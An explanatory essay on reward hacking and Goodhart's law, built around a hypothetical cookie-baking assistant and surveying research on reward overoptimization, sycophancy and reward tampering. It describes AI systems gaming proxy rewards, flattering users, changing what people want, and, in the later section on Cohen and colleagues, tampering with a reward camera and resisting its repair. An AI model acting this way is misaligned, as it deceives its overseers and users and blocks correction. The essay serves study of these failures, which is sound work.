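# Why a system trained on a proxy reward may overshoot its designers' aim or change what people want

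## Proxy rewards and the cookie assistant

A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for something the designers of an AI system care about but cannot measure directly. Developers train many systems to raise such scores. A well-known problem is that a system that becomes very good at raising its score may do so in ways nobody wanted. It may produce far more of the measured thing than anyone has a use for. If the score depends on what people want, the system may also raise it by changing what they want, since that may be easier than satisfying them.

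### Training on a score

In this field, an agent is anything that observes a situation and picks actions, such as a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner or a chatbot. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training with rewards, the agent tries actions without being told which to take, and the training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The training aims for a high total reward over the long run, so an agent can learn to accept a low reward now to get higher ones later, much as a chess player gives up a pawn for a better position.

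Training a chatbot is not much more complicated. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives its language model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI admits that every signal it tries has quirks.

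Designers can sometimes reward exactly what they want. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives chess as the easy case, where the reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for everything else. Designers don't need to add points for protecting the queen, because the queen matters only so far as it helps to win. The score and the intended aim (what the designers wanted the score to track) are the same.

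Few things outside board games are like this. In a 2020 article in Quanta Magazine, the Stanford researcher Dorsa Sadigh remarked that most people, if asked what a self-driving car should do, would say it should avoid collisions. But a car with no other goal drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Programmers who try to list everything a passenger wants always leave something out.

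According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), developers use proxy rewards because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because qualities such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Developers may ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which they will prefer, have another AI system judge the answers, or run an automatic check, such as a test suite for code. Each substitute misses part of what people want. A model that predicts human approval can end up rewarding an authoritative tone or neat formatting, and an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. An automatic check that covers only the final answer cannot distinguish careful reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

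Wang and colleagues write *r*\* for the objective the developers have in mind and *r̃* for the proxy, and they call a reward misspecified whenever *r̃* fails to preserve the order in which *r*\* ranks the possible outputs. This is a demanding standard. The proxy may get every number wrong and still pass, provided it puts better outputs above worse ones, but a single pair in the wrong order is enough to fail it. Nearly every proxy in practical use must be misspecified in this sense, and many of them are useful anyway. Reward hacking is the more serious matter: a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the intended aim. (Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its aim once it becomes a target, concerns the road from the one to the other.)

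Learning the reward from people, instead of writing it by hand, does not remove the problem. Van Roy describes an experiment that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People watched pairs of short clips of play and chose the better of each pair. The researchers fitted a reward function to those choices and trained an agent on it. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people choose partly by what they expect to happen next, so they reasonably favour a clip that is heading somewhere good, but the researchers' method produced a reward that counted a step on the way as valuable in itself.

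In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks were a reasonable proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

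A maximiser is a system that picks whichever available plan it expects to score highest. Training on a reward does not necessarily produce one, because training can make a behaviour more likely without giving the system a goal. The example that follows assumes a maximiser because it is the simplest case to reason about. Anyone who knows how plans are scored and which plans are available can work out what it will do.

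### The assistant and its three scores

A household assistant can bake, shop, carry plates and talk to its owner, who wants two cookies a day. The designers roughly want her to have her cookies when she would like them and the rest of her life to go on as before. No instrument measures this, so they have to choose something they can count. Here are three candidates.

The simplest is the number of cookies eaten. A more considerate designer might count wants satisfied, treating each cookie the owner wants that day as one want and adding up how many the assistant meets. Or the designer might take the share of wants satisfied, which divides that count by the number of wants she has. If she wants *w* cookies and eats *e*, the scores are *e*, the smaller of *e* and *w*, and the smaller of *e* and *w* divided by *w*. For an owner who wants two, they come out like this:

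| What happens that day | Cookies eaten | Wants satisfied | Share of wants satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats one cookie | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| She eats two | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| She eats twenty | 20 | 2 | 100% |

All three scores and the owner's satisfaction rise from one cookie to two, so designers who tested the assistant only on days when cookies were scarce would have no reason to prefer one score over another. Past two, the count of cookies eaten keeps increasing, while the other two scores stop rising.

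That fixes the overeating, but the stopping point, *w*, depends on a person who lives with the assistant. Suppose the assistant can hypnotise her, where hypnosis stands for any influence that changes what a person wants without going through her own judgement. Increasing her appetite would then let the assistant satisfy a larger number of wants, while reducing it would make it easier to satisfy 100% of them.

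Three different things can go wrong here, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

One way a proxy reward can fail is by producing too much of what it measures. Suppose an assistant is scored on how many cookies its owner eats. She still wants two, but the assistant coaxes her into eating twenty. Everyone can see that this is a mistake, including the owner, and she will presumably complain.

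The assistant may also change what the person wants. If she comes to want twenty cookies and gets twenty, she is content and doesn't complain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) recounts a closely parallel example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess. The robot could clean the house, but it could also close its cameras or make messes in order to clean them up. Making a mess to clean it up is like creating a want to satisfy it. However, the householder can see that the robot spilled flour on purpose and object, whereas the assistant has changed the person whose opinion the designers would have asked for.

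The last is uncertainty over which wants should count, which arises even if the system does not misbehave. Suppose the owner wants two cookies at breakfast and five at midnight, and on most days also wishes she cared less about cookies. Even if the designers could read her mind perfectly, they would find all three wants and still not know which should count as *w*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the Quanta Magazine article that people's preferences change with their mood and over their lifetime, and that their actions do not always live up to their ideals. He suggests that machines could learn "meta-preferences", which are a person's preferences about which changes in her preferences are acceptable. That would help with the midnight cookies, but it would help less if meta-preferences can change too, and there is no obvious reason why they could not.

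When the assistant makes too many cookies, the fault is in the score, because the designers know what they want but have written down something else. Uncertainty over wants is a problem with the aim itself, which the designers have not finished deciding on. The case where the assistant changes what a person wants is hard because it involves both problems. To say that the hypnotised owner has been wronged, someone has to hold that her earlier wish for two cookies outranks her present, sincere wish for twenty. That is probably right, but it is a claim about which wants count, and none of the three scores includes it.

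In real systems, it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Quanta Magazine gives the example of YouTube, whose recommendation system aimed to maximise viewing time. According to researchers and users, it began suggesting increasingly extreme videos. The same rise in viewing time could result from the system finding more of what viewers already liked, keeping them watching longer than they meant to, or giving them new tastes.

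### Midas, Wiener and Bostrom

The worry is much older than computers. Van Roy opens his lecture notes with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food, his water and his daughter as a result. This is a clear example of the first failure, because Midas gets exactly what he asked for. In Van Roy's version a genie grants the wish, and Van Roy adds that the story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what the king valued and had stopped early on to ask whether he meant food as well. Russell also compares robots to Midas in an article from the Future of Life Institute. The article imagines a domestic robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house, and might cook the cat.

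Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, turned the fable into an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. He therefore advised making certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

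People usually quote that sentence without its condition. Wiener was writing about machines that we cannot effectively interfere with once they are running, because they act too fast and too irrevocably for us to learn in time that we should. An owner who can push the cookies away or switch the assistant off will put up with a bad score for an afternoon at most. Too much of the measured thing becomes dangerous when correction comes late, as it did for the bottle manufacturer. But if the assistant has changed what its owner wants, even a working off switch within reach doesn't solve the problem, because she no longer wants to use it. Wiener came close to this point in the same article when he compared machines to a clever Greek slave in a less intelligent Roman's household, who must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

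In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version "perverse instantiation". He considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must express that goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Whatever the programmer writes may have a perverse instantiation, which Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains as a way of satisfying the final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In Bostrom's best-known case, an AI has the goal of making people smile. The programmers imagine it telling jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. A commentary on the book published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributes the oversight to the programmers' own biases and filters, which lead them to think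 of the benevolent methods and overlook the others.

Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) reports a companion case from Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. The electrodes change what people feel, whereas the paralysis changes only their faces, so they smile while still badly wanting it to stop. Hypnosis, in the cookie example, directly changes what the person wants.

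*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, argues that a machine clever enough to do these things would know that nobody intended them, but would do them anyway because its goal is to make people smile. What the programmers had in mind would be just one more fact about the world. This is correct for a maximiser, more or less by definition, because it chooses between plans only by their expected score. The cookie assistant could accurately explain why its owner is better off with two cookies and still fetch eighteen more.

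The genie comparison is misleading in one respect. The genie in Wiener's retelling of the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him, whereas the assistant has no hostility toward its owner. Much of the reason for using these systems is that they find methods people have not thought of, so an unforeseen solution is not a bad sign in itself. A chess program that wins with a move its programmers would never have considered has done its job, because in chess the score is the aim.

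## Why a measure parts from its aim when pushed further

The number of cookies eaten is a good score for the household assistant up to a point, and a made-up formula makes that point easy to find. Suppose that eating *c* cookies in a day benefits the owner by 4*c* − *c*², where 4*c* is her pleasure in eating and *c*² is the harm from spoiled dinners and bad nights. The exact numbers don't matter as long as the harm grows faster than the pleasure, as it does with most pleasant things.

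| Cookies eaten (the score) | Owner's benefit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −60 |
| 20 | −320 |

Every cookie adds 1 to the score. The first also adds 3 to the owner's benefit and the second adds 1, but the third subtracts 1 and the twentieth subtracts 35. After four cookies, she is no better off than if she had eaten none.

Designers who had only seen her eat two cookies or fewer would have no sign of trouble. If they asked her to compare pairs of such days, she would always prefer the day with more cookies, so the score would predict all her answers. It would even pass Wang and colleagues' strict test, since it puts no pair in the wrong order.

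If she rated the days in numbers, the designers could see that the second cookie did less good than the first, but they still couldn't work out what the twentieth would do. The formula 4*c* − *c*² + *c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2) gives the same benefit as the original for zero, one and two cookies, because the added term is zero in each case. But for three cookies it gives 9 instead of 3, and for twenty it gives 6,520 instead of −320. Even perfect records of a thousand two-cookie days wouldn't be enough to choose between the formulas. The designers would also need to know something about how stomachs handle larger numbers of cookies.

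This matters only because an assistant that maximises its reward leaves the range the designers had seen as soon as it can, since the higher scores are outside it.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone puts pressure on them "for control purposes". People now use the law more loosely, for almost any measure that becomes unreliable once it is made a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

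*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the assistant tries twenty recipes, one a day, and adopts the one the owner ate most of. How much she eats depends partly on the recipe and partly on luck, such as whether she skipped lunch. The winner is probably a good recipe that was also served on a lucky day, so she will tend to eat a little less of it from then on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best one.

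In a simple case, true quality and luck both follow a bell curve and vary equally. On average, half of any lead over the mean is then luck, so a recipe that beat the mean by four cookies will beat it by only two in the long run. The assistant can correct its measurements for this. Choosing by the count does no harm, because the recipe with the highest count is still the best bet.

That reassurance depends on how often the noise creates very large gaps between the measure and the goal, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless, and strong when it does harm. If the assistant's counter occasionally records a dropped tray as forty cookies eaten, the very highest counts will mostly come from dropped trays.

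In *extremal* Goodhart, as with the twenty cookies, selecting for a high score moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the same rule applies everywhere. For a tenth of a cookie, the squared term in the owner's benefit subtracts only 0.01 from 0.4, so a straight line fits the data well. For twenty cookies, it subtracts 400 from 80. The rule can also change, as it would if the owner had an allergy that set in at the tenth cookie.

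*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes a measure that was only a sign of the goal, not a cause of it. The owner may eat more cookies and enjoy her day more when friends visit. An assistant that coaxes her into eating extra cookies on a day without visitors raises the count without bringing the friends. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything.

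*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. If a bakery learns that the assistant reorders whatever the owner eats most of, it can halve the size of its cookies so that the owner eats more of them. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. The assistant can exploit its designers as the breeders exploited the officials, by breaking every cookie in two before serving it.

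The variants often occur together. Breaking cookies in two, for example, is both causal and adversarial. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Discounting for luck helps with noise, and testing on days with many cookies helps with extremes, but neither helps much against someone who is gaming the measure.

### Values the score leaves out

In the cookie curve, the harm comes from the cookies themselves. We could instead assume that every extra cookie is good in itself and that the harm comes from what it displaces. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) took this view in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and proved a theorem about scores that leave out some of what people value.

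In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better for her if nothing else changes. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so giving up some of one makes room for more of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person gives a robot a score to maximize, but the score depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the score, and in the long run makes it as high as possible.

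The cookie example fits this model if the owner values both cookies and comfort. The score includes only cookies, but her benefit is 4*c* plus her comfort, and her comfort can be at most −*c*².

If the robot ever settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the score must be at its lowest possible value. As long as the owner's comfort is above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by giving up a little of that comfort to bake a little more, so it has not yet settled.

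Driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. For their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, they proved that for any score that omits an attribute and any level of benefit, however low, the attribute's floor can be set low enough that the robot eventually drives the person's benefit to that level or below, whatever route it takes. They also proved the converse, that without compactness a robot can push some incomplete score to its limit while the person's benefit keeps returning to an acceptable level.

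How badly the owner fares depends mostly on the floor, the lowest level her comfort can reach. If her comfort cannot fall below −9, the robot has to stop at three cookies, and her benefit is 3, only one less than the best possible. With a floor of −400, it goes on to twenty cookies and a benefit of −320. With a floor of −10,000, it reaches a hundred cookies and a benefit of −9,600. Her tastes and the score are the same in all three cases. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, described the theorem similarly, saying roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

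Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. If the system is scored only on revenue and engagement quality, it scores best with about 7.1 for each and nothing for diversity or well-being, which lowers the total to about 14. The loss is limited because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

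How much of life resembles the model is debatable. The model makes a strong assumption that everything competes for the same resources, since a baking assistant cannot exchange its owner's friendship with her sister for flour. But the exchanges a system can make depend on its abilities, and one that could trade, persuade and borrow would find more things to give up. The NeurIPS meta-review was favourable overall but noted concerns about whether the results apply to real settings and about the conditions not being very transparent.

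The theorem also assumes that the score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person can gain steadily if she keeps updating the score to include the attributes she cares about most at that moment. This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with her reactions, and doesn't hinder her from rewriting the score. Wiener's factory owner could not react quickly enough to meet the second condition.

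Designers could try to put everything they care about into the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate how much they would have to specify. They consider a very capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes, not on how it brings them about. They define a catastrophe as a result well below what an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about the world or the designers' wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, has no such knowledge, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.

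Their theorem sets a minimum number of bits of information about the designers' true preferences that a safe reward must contain. This minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, divided by the chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the minimum is a million times the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to supply a very long list of safe alternatives.

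This alarming result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People's preferences don't fit that assumption, since someone who minds a blackout on Monday will mind one on Tuesday too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the minimum stays huge, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. That assumption is doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", which an agent can bring about in many ways. The bound is more convincing for a system that starts with no knowledge of what people like than for one built on a language model, which has learned a good deal about it from text.

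### Measuring the turn in language models

Designers can rarely plot the true benefit against the score, because the true benefit is hard to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI avoided this problem by replacing people with a large reward model, which is a model that predicts which answers people prefer. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true benefit. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

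Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

The experimenters optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and they keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model itself. They measured how far either method moved the distribution of answers from the original model's using a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

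The gold score rose and then fell. The curves that fitted it best were:

- for best-of-*n*, *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy model. With α = 4 and β = 1, the best-of-*n* curve is the same as the cookie curve and peaks at *d* = 2. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently because logarithms grow slowly, and with the same constants it would peak at about *d* = 20.

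Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose after looking at results for up to a thousand answers, then predicted the results for up to sixty thousand.

With larger proxy models, the gold score turned down later and less steeply. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started from a better position and gained less, but it overshot by about the same amount as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, because ordinary noise alone would have slowed the gold score's rise but never made it fall. Their example is a proxy that learns from its data that longer answers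 are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

The experiment leaves out two things that matter for the cookie assistant. It used a gold model in place of a person, so the results do not cover any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

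### Later findings

That experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, which are long out of date, but researchers have found the same divergence with newer methods. Wang and colleagues report a similar decline in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model but evidently still relies on a proxy.

Many developers now grade answers with a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions at first improved on both its training rubric and a more trusted "gold" score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 of the 600 training steps, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. The gold score then fell slightly, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 steps. On science questions it fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

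Adding a reward for correct answers does not always help, because the model may earn its points in other ways. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, citing sources, following a format and being right, which was the hardest of the four. The model learned to search a lot and produce citations that looked well grounded. With the reward at about 0.50, the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers doubled the maximum answer length, in case they had been cutting the model off too early, but accuracy collapsed again. They attribute this to the reward adding up its parts, which let points for behaviour make up for a wrong answer.

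Some proxy rewards mistakenly favor a single feature of an answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, presumably because an apology is often a reasonable part of a good answer.

True quality does not always rise and then fall as optimisation increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer five points too high, which does no harm because it still ranks the answers correctly. Harm requires errors that favour the answers optimisation selects. The same paper reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that choose among answers without retraining the model. Depending on the conditions, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

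The accuracy of a legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have fallen almost from the start of training. It scored 50% on 84 test questions after 15 training steps and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward increased, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no sign of the decline. If the model improved at first, it did so within the first 15 steps. By the end of training, it was getting 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously got right, and it had corrected only 4 earlier errors. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

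Developers would like to know in advance where the peak lies, if there is one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a developer should let a model move from its starting point, given the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. More comparisons should allow the model to move further, but Gao and colleagues' formulas do not directly give the right distance for a given number of comparisons.

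### Confusing means with ends

In the cases so far, either the error was large or the optimisation was long. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed that a slight error of one kind can be enough to produce the worst possible result. The error is to treat something a person values as a means to something else as if she valued it for its own sake.

In their introductory example, Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case she would much rather have a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same either way, and an assistant that wrongly guesses she likes the taste will keep cooking vegetables.

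The error is to confuse the reward of a situation with its value. The reward is how good the situation is in itself, and the value is how much reward (compared with the long-run average) someone can expect from there onwards by acting as well as possible. A learned reward contains this error if, apart from a change of scale, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, for some β above 0 and up to 1, where a small β means slight confusion.

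The model world has three states. In the common state nothing happens, and the reward is 0. From there the agent can move to the means, where the reward is −1, and then to the end, where the reward is a large number *M*. After reaching the end, it returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on again. The agent can also stay at the means indefinitely.

Suppose that *M* is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now let the learned reward be correct except that it gives 5 for being at the means, a twentieth of what it gives for the end. Under this reward, going round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there for ever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in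 this world. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for the means, only 1% of the reward for the end, would have made the agent stay.

Marklund and colleagues proved that in this small world any confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome if *M* is large enough and the wait is long enough. Two features make a world vulnerable. First, the person must highly value something that the agent cannot reach often. Second, there must be a useful step towards it that the agent can repeat or prolong at will, even though the person is worse off at that step than on average.

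A kitchen has both features. The owner enjoys cookies only now and then, because she soon has enough. If the assistant learns from her choices, it will find that she prefers having a tray in the oven to having the oven cold, because she expects cookies to follow. An assistant that concluded she wanted the tray in the oven for its own sake could keep the oven on low all day and never take the tray out, which would heat the kitchen and use gas without giving her any cookies.

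The usual way of learning rewards from pairs of clips causes this confusion between value and reward because it assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. The agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* is an example. Marklund and colleagues proved that if the clips are single steps and there is enough data, the method learns the value and uses it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

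The main theorem covers only the three-state world and assumes an agent that maximises its reward, which training may not produce. Marklund and colleagues also concede that their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice. They expect the problem to be more widespread, and illustrate it with an imagined AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and then for longer and longer. The imagined AI therapist learns its reward from choices between transcripts of professional therapists' work, so it earns reward for each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward, so the highest-scoring therapy is an endless series of one-minute exercises. The company would surely notice and correct this, but the AI therapist might then keep patients at another intermediate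 step.

Designers often reward the means on purpose, because an agent that receives reward only at the very end may take a long time to learn anything. But when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent in 1998 for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, it learned to ride in circles around the goal. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell published a method of adding such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. In essence, the agent loses for each step away from the goal what it gained for the step towards it, so riding in circles earns nothing. Designers can do this because they know which rewards they added, whereas a reward learned from people's choices mixes means and ends without any record of which is which.

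## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

A system trained on a score does not necessarily try to maximise it. Similarly, people who move to another country often pick up the local accent because it makes them easier to understand, but few of them try to acquire it.

Suppose a camera above the kitchen table counts the cookies the owner eats, and a computer uses the count as the reward for training a household assistant. During training the assistant bakes, she eats about two cookies a day, and the camera counts them correctly. Later the assistant becomes far more capable. It could now coax her into eating twenty a day, or tamper with the camera so that the computer receives a count of twenty when she has eaten none. Whether it would do either depends on what it learned in training, and researchers disagree about what that is.

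### Three accounts of what training produces

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would pursue the reward signal itself. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. The designers send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what that something is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because somebody sent every reward the agent has received.

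Cohen explains the problem with a magic box in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A screen on the box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and the number is always right. The designers therefore don't have to find a good proxy, but they still have to get the number to the agent, so they point a camera at the screen and have software read it. The agent could suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number the software reads. The two guesses agree unless something comes between the box and the camera, in which case only the guess about the software is right.

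This argument holds even if the system has only a little doubt about what its reward tracks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cookie assistant thinks it 99% likely that its reward tracks the cookies eaten and 1% likely that it tracks the number reaching the computer. If it spends a day interfering with the camera instead of baking, it loses 2 if the reward tracks cookies. If the reward tracks the number, a reading of twenty gains it 18 that day and every day afterwards. Over a thousand days the expected gain is about 180 and the expected loss about 2, so a maximiser would try it. It would then find that its reward had tracked the number all along, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from repairing the camera. Because of that last step, Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent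 of this sort.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. The program that computes the reward is a physical part of the world, so an agent may be able to alter it. The closest biological parallel is Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, in which an electrode directly stimulated the pleasure centre of a rat's brain. People can easily see how such shortcuts lead to reward, and there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see it too.

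That claim depends mostly on the words "designed to maximise reward". Cohen and colleagues likewise say their conclusion follows from a few assumptions, and it requires an agent that works out where its reward comes from and chooses plans by the reward it expects. Training might not produce such an agent.

Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that reward is not in general what a trained agent aims at, and he defends that position in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He says that reward strengthens whatever was going on inside the agent just before the reward arrived. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot gets better at recognising rubbish and steering its arm, because it was doing those things just before each press. It wasn't thinking about the button, so the presses don't strengthen any tendency to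 seek it out. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can know this without wanting the button pressed.

Training that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably comes with the reward, such as rubbish in the bin. The resulting system may therefore not pursue reward itself, although people who study reinforcement learning sometimes argue that it must. Theorems showing that certain learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward rest on the assumption that the learner tries everything. A robot that did so would soon damage itself, for example by driving down the stairs. Many people know that cocaine would be extremely rewarding but never touch it, largely because they care about things the drug would ruin.

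On Turner's account, the cookie assistant acts out of habit. It bakes about two cookies, carries them to the table, and leaves the camera alone, even though it understands what the camera is for.

This argument is convincing for methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. It is much less convincing for an agent that searches for the plan with the highest expected reward, because such an agent does consider reward when it chooses. Turner now acknowledges a different difficulty with language models. A language model learns a great deal about reward from text before it receives any, so a thought such as "this should score well" can already be present when the reward arrives, and the reward can strengthen it. Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

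Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues instead in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that training gives a system shallow drives for things that went along with success. He compares these drives to the human taste for sugar. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweet and fatty foods, which led them to eat well in the environment where they lived. When people later learned to manufacture food, the same liking led them to Oreos. The taste was the same, but people now had far more ways to satisfy it, and the best one was no longer healthy.

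An assistant of this kind might have acquired a drive for an empty plate, or for the owner's smile at the first bite, because these occurred when the count rose. As its abilities grew, it would find things that satisfy the drive better than cookies do. It might spend its time emptying plates. The camera's count could fall to zero without the assistant trying to raise it, and the owner might not get her two cookies either.

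| | If it could raise the count without cookies | If it became far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | It does so | It protects the false count from repair |
| Turner | It leaves the camera alone | It serves her much as before |
| Soares | It does so only if that happens to feed its drive | It makes whatever feeds the drive best |

All of these assistants behave alike on an ordinary day in the kitchen. Soares makes a similar point about our ancestors. One theory is that they cared about reproducing. Another is that they cared about things like food and sex, and would invent birth control as soon as they could. Under both theories, the cleverer ones would leave more descendants, so nobody could have told which theory was right by watching them. He concludes that the helpfulness of today's AI systems is not evidence either way, and that odd cases are more informative. For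 example, someone who saw early humans go to great lengths for honeycomb might have had some idea of how later humans would behave.

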